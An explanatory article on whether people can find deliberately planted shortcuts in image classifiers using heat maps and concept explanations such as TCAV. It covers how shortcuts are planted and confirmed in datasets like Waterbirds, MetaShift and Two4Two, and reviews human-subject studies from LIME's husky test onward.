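# Can people find planted shortcuts in vision models with concept explanations? The human-subject tests

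## What is a planted-shortcut test?

A planted-shortcut test measures whether people can find a known flaw in an image classifier. Researchers train a classifier that relies on the wrong feature, give it to participants along with an explanation of its behaviour, and count how many participants find the flaw. The tests belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do.

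*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of case these tests imitate. An engineer who builds models to detect knee arthritis in radiographs receives a finished neural network that a hospital is about to start using. She doesn't know that the network detects arthritis using a hospital tag in the image. The question is whether she could find this out with the explanation tools researchers have built for this purpose.

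Shortcuts also occur in real medical data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two largest sources. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's, so recognising the hospital would greatly help a network guess the diagnosis.

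### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy can miss them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. What counts as proper depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with *Waterbirds*, a standard research dataset that shows birds against land or water. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but it is the right feature if the task is to classify them by habitat. In medicine, it takes a specialist to judge whether a feature is a shortcut.

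The terminology is inconsistent. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" as other names for the same phenomenon. (Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.) *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a useful distinction. It calls a misleading pattern in the data a spurious correlation, whether or not the model uses it, and reserves "shortcut" for cases where the model relies on the pattern.

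*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists real examples of shortcuts in medical images, including surgical skin markings, left-right markers on X-rays, the make of an MRI scanner, chest drains, and cues too subtle for people to see. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain finds patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need treatment. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) raise a newer concern in *ShortKit-ML*, which is that hospitals increasingly build on large pre-trained models, and a shortcut in one of those models can pass into every application built on it.

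Developers normally check a model on images held back from training, but these come from a random split of the same collection, so they contain the same shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy task in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules do well on held-back images, so accuracy on those images doesn't show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that nothing in standard training stops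 a model from using only such cues.

The pneumonia study shows how large the effect can be. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. They trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, and it scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined X-rays from the first two. When the researchers tested the network on each of those two separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

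In another demonstration, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid beer or refried beans, which no one would expect a knee to show. According to Medical Independent (2025), the models reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

Testing a model at another hospital helps, but a drop in its score doesn't show what caused it, and a shortcut that exists in every hospital, such as the chest drain, may cause no drop. Zech and colleagues noticed some of the cues in their data only after going through images by hand. One of these cues was that one department stored its scans with inverted colours. Explanations are supposed to make such cues easier to find.

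### Why plant one?

Suppose the engineer looks at an explanation and concludes that the network uses the gap between the bones. Her conclusion is plausible because doctors look there too, but nobody can check it, because nobody knows what a naturally trained network actually uses. People therefore end up judging the explanation by how plausible it is.

Researchers can test an explanation without knowing what the model relies on. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes one such test, which blanks out whatever the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. A known weakness is that the blanked images may look unlike anything the model saw in training. The test also measures only whether the explanation fits the model, not whether a person can use it. If researchers plant the shortcut themselves,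 they know the right answer and can also check whether a person reading the explanation finds it.

### What participants get to look at

The most common aid is a heat map, which marks the pixels that some method scores as important. The simplest method computes how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Each map covers one picture, so the viewer has to look through many and generalise. A map also shows only where the important pixels are, so the viewer has to guess which feature the model uses there. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images with parts covered up, gives the example of eye photographs, where a map can highlight the correct region while the model uses the wrong feature inside it.

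Concept explanations use properties that people have words for, such as stripes. In one version, the user supplies the concept as a set of example images, and the method measures how much the model's output depends on it. TCAV, described below, is the best-known method of this type. In the other, software discovers the concepts. One method that Yeh and colleagues review cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and scores each group's importance to a class. The user sees example images with the relevant regions highlighted and has to work out what those regions have in common.

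A newer method for discovering concepts, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), applies a sparse autoencoder to a chest X-ray model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 12,288 features, the method keeps the 120 that best separate images with a collapsed lung from images without one. A language model then rates how spurious each one looks, which the user has to do in the older methods.

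A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered so that the model's output changes. If the output changes from "arthritis" to "healthy" and the visible difference between the two images is a missing tag, the viewer has a strong hint that the model relies on the tag. Making such copies requires a good enough image generator.

Methods for finding influential training examples rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's result on a given test image. For the knee network, many of the top-ranked images would ideally be tagged radiographs, but the viewer still has to notice the tag.

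Some models are designed to be readable. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of readable concepts, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint", then predicts the label from those scores alone. A prototype model compares parts of an image with patches it learned from training images. The engineer can't apply either idea to the network she already has, so she would have to train a new one.

Finally, the example baseline shows people images and the model's outputs, with no further explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) arranges 50 images in five columns, from those the model very confidently assigns to one class to those it very confidently assigns to the other. Any feature that changes steadily from left to right may be one the model uses.

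### TCAV, step by step

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Several of the human-subject tests use TCAV or methods derived from it.

Suppose the engineer does suspect the tag. She collects a set of radiographs that carry a tag and a set of random radiographs. A few dozen images can be enough; Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept in one case. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at some layer $l$, which are the numbers $f_l(x)$ that the layer produces for an image $x$. Then she fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of the tagged images from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, points towards the tagged side, and is scaled to length one.

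Next she takes every image of the class she cares about, here arthritis, and asks whether a tiny step along $v$ would raise the arthritis score. Write $h$ for the part of the network that turns the activations at layer $l$ into that score. The sensitivity of image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

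Suppose a layer has two units and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. If one image's gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$, then $S = 0.40 - 0.12 = 0.28$, so a step towards "tag" raises the score. If another image's gradient is $(0.1, -0.3)$, then $S = 0.08 - 0.18 = -0.10$, so the same step lowers it.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class images}}$$

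If 82 of 100 arthritis images have a positive value, the score is 0.82. Only the sign of each value matters, so an image whose arthritis score would barely rise counts as much as one whose arthritis score would rise sharply. The 0.82 therefore does not mean that the tag accounts for 82% of the decision.

Training the classifier on any two sets of images produces a direction, even if the "concept" images are random. So the engineer repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept gives similar scores across runs, while a meaningless one might score 0.82 in one run and 0.20 in the next, and average near 0.5. She uses a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean differs from 0.5, and discards concepts that fail. Because she is testing more than one hypothesis, she applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter.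 The test is two-sided because a score reliably near zero is also informative, since it means the concept lowers the class score.

Even when the statistics are sound, TCAV detects association, which need not be causation. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that classifies animals only by colour, with data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The direction for "cat" then lies close to the direction for "white", so "cat" can look important to a model that does not use it. A concept's direction may also partly reflect something else, such as a particular hospital's scanner in the knee example if every tagged radiograph comes from that hospital.

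The other limit is that TCAV scores only the concepts that somebody supplies. This matters more for the engineer as she was at the start, when she suspected nothing. If she never thinks to collect tagged radiographs, TCAV won't produce a score for the tag.

### The five steps of a test

The published tests differ a lot in their details, but most of them go through the same steps.

1. Plant the shortcut. Researchers alter the training data so that some feature goes along with a label, for instance by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand radiographs of all the youngest patients, and train a model on the result.
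2. Confirm that the model uses it. A pattern in the data may leave the model unaffected, so researchers change the feature while holding everything else fixed and check whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues turn this check into a number, the spurious score.
3. Show participants the model's behaviour with one of the aids above. Here researchers also decide whether to warn people that there may be a shortcut, which makes for a very different task.
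4. Ask a question that the answer key can settle, or at least bear on.
5. Score the answers. Calling a feature relevant when the model uses it is a hit, and calling it relevant when the model does not is a false alarm. Researchers need both counts, since a participant who suspects everything will never miss a shortcut.

Choosing what to ask participants is difficult, and Sixt and colleagues consider several options. Predicting the model's output on new images demands a lot of understanding, and participants in earlier work did badly at it. Asking whether the model is fit for use sounds realistic, but in pilot studies people approved models they knew to be biased, so approval doesn't show that they missed the flaw. Sixt and colleagues settled on asking participants to rate each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Adebayo and colleagues did ask whether participants would recommend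 the model, on a five-point scale, and why.

The test means little without a comparison condition. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants with concept explanations identify the tag (again an invented number). The explanations contain radiographs in which the tag is visible, so perhaps 60 people would have spotted it in the bare images too, or guessed it because a tag is odd in a picture of a knee. People do find flaws without explanations. Sixt and colleagues cite Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which ordinary users discovered favoured white people over people of colour by looking at the crops.

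A planted-shortcut test needs a control group that works without the explanation. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, this group sees only the model's predictions. Sixt and colleagues give theirs a sorted grid of images, which is a harder baseline to beat because it is already a sensible way to study a model. They also show every group the same number of images, so that no group does better just because it saw more.

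## How is a shortcut planted, and how is the model's use of it confirmed?

A test's answer key is right only if the model learned the planted shortcut. If the model never learned to use the hospital tag, researchers who haven't checked the model will mark a participant wrong for correctly concluding that the tag plays no role.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear on an ocean or lake, and 5% appear in a forest. The proportions are reversed for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

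Bird type and background together give four groups of images. A model that relies on the background will do badly on the groups where bird and background don't match, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on these images in several ways. An ordinary network, trained to minimise the average error and stopped early, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. Another network, also stopped early but trained to minimise the error of the worst group, scored 93.2% on average and 86.0% on its worst group. Both were trained on images with the same link between birds and backgrounds, but only the ordinary network depended on it heavily. The averages stay high because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups as in the training data, where most birds match their background.

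Training the ordinary network until it fitted every training image raised its worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. This is consistent with the observation in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) that the shortcut in *Waterbirds* is a simple feature, which networks learn very early in training.

### Photographs sorted by scene

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, build shortcuts by sorting ordinary photographs instead of cutting and pasting images. They use existing labels for the objects and settings in each photograph to form sets such as "cat with sink". One of their tasks is to tell cats from dogs when most of the training cats are indoors and most of the training dogs are outdoors.

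The researcher can choose how many exceptions (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) to include. Liang and Zou kept the training set at 1,700 images and varied only the share of exceptions. A standard network scored 71.5% on its worst group with 12% exceptions, 70.1% with 6%, and 56.2% with 1%, which is about 17 images.

They also made a version from a second photo collection, in which the objects in view define the scene. Furniture and kitchen items count as indoors, and vehicles and sports equipment as outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, used this version and *Waterbirds* in a study where people removed unwanted concepts from readable models. Before anyone removed anything, the two models they tested differed a lot in how far they fell on their worst group:

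| Model | Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net (a prototype model) | *Waterbirds* | 92.3% | 71.9% |
| PIP-Net | *MetaShift* | 80.9% | 52.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM (a concept bottleneck model) | *Waterbirds* | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM | *MetaShift* | 92.9% | 84.5% |

On *MetaShift*, PIP-Net loses 28.5 points on its worst group, while Post-hoc CBM loses only 8.4. Both models were trained on the same photographs, but the scene shortcut affects Post-hoc CBM much less, so a person looking for it in that model is looking for a weaker effect.

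Worst-group accuracy is indirect evidence, though, because the groups contain different photographs, which may differ in more than the scene. An outdoor cat may be further from the camera or half hidden by grass, making it harder to recognise even if the network doesn't use the scene. The rare groups also have fewer training examples. Changing only the suspected feature within an image is a more direct check.

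### Adding a mark to one class

Adebayo and colleagues check their models this way. They use three sets of images: hand radiographs in five age groups, knee radiographs in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a shortcut, they use a "spurious contamination function", which takes an image, its label and a signal. If the label is the chosen class, the function adds the signal to the image. Otherwise, it returns the image unchanged.

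The experiments use three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. In the hand radiographs, pre-puberty is the class chosen to carry the signal, so every pre-puberty training image has the tag and no other image does. For each condition, five networks are then trained on the altered images in the usual way, each from a different random starting point.

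To find out whether a network learned the signal, they compute its spurious score. For a signal $c$ and its chosen class $j$, this is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ once } c \text{ is added to } x \;\big|\; \text{model does not predict } j \text{ for the clean image } x\big)$$

Suppose the network classifies 40 of 200 clean hand radiographs as pre-puberty (the results are invented). The researchers exclude those 40 because they can't switch to pre-puberty. They then paste a tag onto each of the other 160 and run the network again. If it now classifies 144 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.90.

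Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. If only 8 of the 160 radiographs had switched, the network would score 0.05, which is low enough for this signal and class. To count as normal, it would also have to score below 0.1 for the stripes, the blur and the other four age groups. A network that scored 0.50 would be neither spurious nor normal.

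The normal models let researchers measure false alarms. They also rule out the possibility that a high score arises because a tag might confuse any network that had never seen one. In a normal model, the same tag changes the prediction for fewer than one image in ten.

A high score means that the tag, when present, usually overrides the anatomy. The score doesn't measure how the network classifies images without a tag, and the network may well use the bones for those.

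### Two4Two: shortcuts in the object itself

A tag is easy to add because it is separate from the hand. Many features that a model might misuse, such as colour, belong to the object itself, and researchers can't easily change them in a photograph. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, therefore wrote a program that draws artificial animals.

Another reason they avoided photographs is that people bring their own knowledge to them. In an earlier study with pictures of horses, some participants reasoned about riding equipment. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds gives researchers control, but a dog in a bamboo forest looks odd and may confuse people.

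Each *Two4Two* image shows one of two animals, Peeky or Stretchy, built from eight blocks: four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended to the same position. The other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The program also sets the animal's colour, the background colour, the shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's bend, rotation and position in the image. To plant a shortcut, researchers make one of these attributes depend on the class. The 2021 paper used colour and rotation. Sixt and colleagues, who ran the larger user study with the program, used colour and block shape.

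A network would not need colour if leg position always identified the animal, so Sixt and colleagues made some animals ambiguous. On a leg-position scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48. An animal between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either.

They planted the two shortcuts in different parts of this range:

- **Colour** helps inside the ambiguous zone. There, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Further from the zone, the link gradually disappears.
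- **Block shape** tracks the class outside the zone. Below 0.45, where the animal is clearly a Peeky, most blocks are rather cubic, and above 0.55, where it is clearly a Stretchy, most are rather round. In between, shape is random.

A network that doesn't use colour will therefore make avoidable mistakes on the ambiguous animals. Shape adds no information beyond what the legs show, though a network may still use it. Sixt and colleagues drew the background and the posture at random, regardless of class.

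The resulting network classified 96.7% of test images correctly. To measure what it relied on, Sixt and colleagues drew pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and compared the network's outputs. The output is a logit, a number whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the network's confidence. They report three measures:

1. The prediction flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes.
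2. The median logit change is the typical size of the shift, whatever its direction.
3. $R^2$ measures whether the shift has a consistent direction. They fit a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains. If making animals redder always pushes the output towards Stretchy by a proportionate amount, $R^2$ is 1. If it pushes some images one way and some the other at random, $R^2$ is close to 0.

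| Attribute | Linked to class in training? | Prediction flips | Median logit change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes, defines the class | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | Yes | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | No | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (pitch) | No | 3.5% | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | No | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
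| Background | No | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (roll) | No | 2.3% | 0.413 | 0.001 |

### What counts as relevant?

Leg position and colour clearly matter to this network. Block shape is harder to judge. Changing the shape flips 39 predictions in 1,000, compared with 36 for the bend and 26 for the background. The typical logit change is smaller for shape than for bending, pitch or yaw. Only $R^2$ clearly separates shape from the attributes unrelated to the class.

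Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. They fixed this answer key before collecting any answers, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the results.

The key is reasonable if "relevant" means that the network has learned a rule about the attribute. Rounder blocks tend to push the output towards Stretchy, which is a weak rule. Bending the animal also changes the output, but in no consistent direction. Another measurement in the study supports this reading. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and its last step computes the logit along one fixed direction, so a change at 90 degrees to that direction has no effect on it. On average, changes in leg position lie at 79.9 degrees to that direction, colour at 85.3 and shape at 88.5, while all the unbiased attributes lie between 89.7 and 90.0.

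But participants have to answer "relevant" or "irrelevant", and missing shape counts as much against them as missing the legs. Someone who looked for cases where shape changes the model's answer would find hardly more than for bending, and could reasonably call both irrelevant. Scores for shape are therefore weaker evidence about an explanation than scores for legs or colour.

$R^2$ also measures only linear effects, so it can miss others. Yaw covers a full circle, so its lowest and highest values give the same view of the animal, and a straight line would describe any effect of yaw poorly. A network could also treat a red background as a sign of Stretchy when the animal is blue and of Peeky when the animal is red, and these effects could cancel out. This is a small concern in *Two4Two*, because such rules would not have helped the network classify the animals, but it would be a bigger one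 in a model trained on natural data.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Planted shortcut | Does it stand out in a single image? | Where is it? | Shortcuts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag or stripes | Yes | In a patch of its own | One |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Background blur | Hardly | Around the object | One |
| Sixt and colleagues | Colour and block shape | No, every animal has some colour and shape | On the object | Two |
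| *Waterbirds* | Land or water | Yes, and the bird looks pasted in | Around the object | One |
| *MetaShift* | Indoors or outdoors | No, the photographs look ordinary | Around the object, spread over many things | One |

The colour shortcut in *Two4Two* is visible only across many images, because a blue Peeky on its own looks no stranger than a red one. By contrast, a person can notice a hospital tag in a single radiograph. The colour shortcut is also harder to see than the shape pattern, which runs through most of the dataset, although the network relies more on colour. In the 2021 paper, only 43% of 30 participants spotted the colour shortcut from example images.

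*Waterbirds* may make the task too easy. Sixt and colleagues object to an older cut-and-paste dataset because its artificial look leads people to suspect the background. *Waterbirds* is also made by cutting and pasting, and it uses some of the same bamboo backgrounds, so the objection should apply to it too.

The shortcut's location matters most for heat maps. Highlighting a tag reveals the shortcut, but highlighting a *Two4Two* animal could mean that the model is using its colour, block shape or legs, which all occupy the same pixels.

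The number of shortcuts affects when people stop looking. Most of these designs plant only one, so a participant who finds it has found everything, whereas in *Two4Two* another remains. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* similarly criticises the standard benchmarks for having only two classes and one simple shortcut.

The designs also differ in how strongly the model depends on the planted shortcut. In a spurious model, adding the signal switches more than 85% of eligible images to the chosen class. In *Two4Two*, changing the colour flips about 7% of predictions. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap matters when comparing results, because a *Two4Two* participant who sees the same number of images will see far fewer in which colour decides the model's prediction.

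## Can people find a planted shortcut with heat maps?

Researchers tested heat maps on people several years before they tested concept explanations. The benefit ranged from large to none, and much of the difference comes from how each test was set up.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can explain a single prediction of any classifier. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each. Then it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The viewer sees the patches that most favour the predicted class, with the rest of the picture in grey.

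"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on people using a deliberately bad classifier. The classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies from only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

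The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged by majority whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

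| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Students' trust in the classifier was an imperfect measure of whether they had found its flaw. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five distrusted it without finding the shortcut. Afterwards, three students still trusted it but all but two had named snow, so at least one named the shortcut and trusted the classifier anyway.

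The larger problem is that all the students saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, and no control group saw them twice without explanations. The classifier's answer matched the snow in all ten photographs, so a student could have worked out the rule just by looking longer. Being asked the same question again may also have made students think their first answer was incomplete.

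LIME probably helped. The 12 students who named snow at first all suggested other cues as well, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that students were much more certain about snow after the explanations. But the design can't show how many of the 13 extra students named snow because of LIME and how many because they looked a second time. It also can't measure false alarms, because the students never judged a classifier that ignored the background.

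### Captions written on the pictures

Kim and colleagues tested heat maps on people in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption at the bottom of each, and trained four networks on versions of this dataset with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" on it. At 30% noise, each caption has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, such as "rabbit".

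A network can learn to read the caption, recognise the object, or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was using the object. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, even the one trained on captions that were always right. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the object, and their accuracy without captions was higher when their training captions had been noisier.

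Fifty crowdworkers then looked at heat maps for two of the networks, the one with no noise and the one with 100% noise. The maps came from two methods that build on the simplest kind of heat map, the gradient map:

- **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their gradient maps.
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up the gradients along a series of pictures that runs from a blank image, usually black, to the real one.

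Each worker judged one network in six rounds, one for each combination of class and map method. In each round, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were.

The heat maps led workers to the more important of the object and the caption only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between the two or rated the wrong one higher. They were very confident at about the same rate whether they were right or wrong. Whenever one heat-map method led workers to the right answer, the other did not, so showing both would not have settled which was more important.

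This is a poor result, because the question named both candidates, so the workers didn't have to think of the caption themselves. But comparing two regions is harder than noticing one. If a map marks both the cab and the word "cab", the viewer has to judge by eye which has more importance in total.

Some of the errors were also false alarms. Workers thought the network trained without noise relied more on the caption than on the cab, when it relied more on the cab. An engineer who trusted their judgment would have tried to fix a problem that was smaller than it looked. Researchers could not have found this kind of error with the husky test.

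The study had no group that rated the pictures without maps, so the 52% can only be compared with guessing.

It also did not test TCAV on people. Yeh and colleagues, whose 2022 review shares an author with the TCAV paper, write that users "were almost always able to predict the correct model source" with TCAV scores, but the original paper reports no such result. Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions and found that they matched closely. The workers saw only heat maps, so the paper compares a calculation with people's reading of a picture.

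People might well do better with TCAV scores on this task, but it would be an easy win. The researchers had already supplied "object" and "caption" as the two concepts, so a participant would only have to see which number was larger. (Researchers have since rerun the caption test with AI models in place of the crowdworkers.)

### Dogs on matching backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of animal photographs, two years before their study with the hospital tag. They built two models with background shortcuts and used only one with the human participants.

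The first model classifies images as birds or dogs. In its training set, all the birds are on a sky background and all the dogs are in a bamboo forest. When Adebayo and colleagues tested it on backgrounds without animals, it still classified sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time. They used this model to check by computer whether 15 kinds of heat map mark the background.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marks the whole background and none of the animal, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The researchers then tried a more realistic target, which weights the background by the map that the same method gives for the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this target. The researchers conclude that the maps pick up the shortcut.

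The second model sorts dogs into ten breeds, and each breed has its own background. Beagles are in a canyon, Chihuahuas are against a blue sky and Great Pyrenees are in snow. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. They played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw dogs with the predicted breed and a heat map, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also picked a reason from a list or wrote their own.

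The participants judged a normal model in the same way, as well as models with other defects. These are the ratings for the normal model and the one with the background shortcut:

| Heat map | Normal model: median | Normal model: mean | Shortcut model: median | Shortcut model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

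Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants as uncertain about the shortcut model. Two of the median ratings leaned towards rejection, but ratings varied widely and some participants recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on random labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. That model misidentified dogs' breeds, and participants mostly gave the wrong labels as their reason.

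For the shortcut model, participants saw dogs on the backgrounds that the model had learned, so most of its labels were probably right and the heat maps were the main sign of trouble. For each type of map, a majority said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but they didn't treat this as a reason to reject the model outright.

With Integrated Gradients, the average rating was slightly higher for the shortcut model than for the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues tested for differences between types of map, not between the two models, so this small gap may be noise. But there is no sign that these maps helped anyone tell a sound model from a flawed one. With SmoothGrad, the shortcut model scored 1.79 points lower than the normal model, a large gap on a five-point scale.

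It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the maps, because nobody rated the models without them. A participant might have become suspicious from seeing every Chihuahua against the same blue sky. A low rating also doesn't prove that the participant identified the background as the problem, since a messy-looking map might lower the rating too. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people are familiar with dogs. Participants may have relied on the labels because they could check them, and they might behave differently on a task where they can't.

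### Huskies and wolves again, with control groups

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) returned to the huskies and wolves with a much better design. Of its 1,150 participants, all crowdworkers, 242 did the husky task. The model again classified the animal by its background.

The researchers asked participants to predict the model's answers rather than asking about trust. They reasoned that a person who understands the model's rule can apply it to new pictures. In each of three rounds, each participant studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

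Participants could look back at the five examples during the test, so they didn't need to memorise them. The new photographs came without heat maps, because viewers can get the answer from a map without learning anything about the model. Colin and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who simply named the animal would score 50%.

Each participant belonged to one of eight groups, about 30 people in each:

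- One group saw the examples without any heat map.
- One group saw an uninformative map, computed from the picture alone without using the model. This checks whether any map at all makes people look more carefully.
- Six groups each saw maps from one real method.

Each person took part in only one condition, so this test doesn't have the second-look problem of the 2016 test. The table shows how accurate each group's predictions were. The last column shows each group's result over the three rounds divided by the result of the group without maps.

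| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Relative to no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient × input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
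| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

The three methods that did significantly better than no map were Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the class score changes. Grad-CAM measures importance at a late layer of the network, where each value covers a large area of the picture, so its maps show broad blobs.

The Grad-CAM group was at 77.6% after five examples. The group without maps never got above 66.2%, even though half of the answers it saw were plainly wrong. People without maps learned something from seeing more examples, but far less than others learned from the best maps. This makes it more plausible that LIME caused a good part of the improvement in 2016, though those participants were graduate students, not crowdworkers.

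The uninformative maps did not help, so the benefit comes from what the real maps show about the model, not from extra attention. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That may be true, but the gap here is small and they don't report it as significant.

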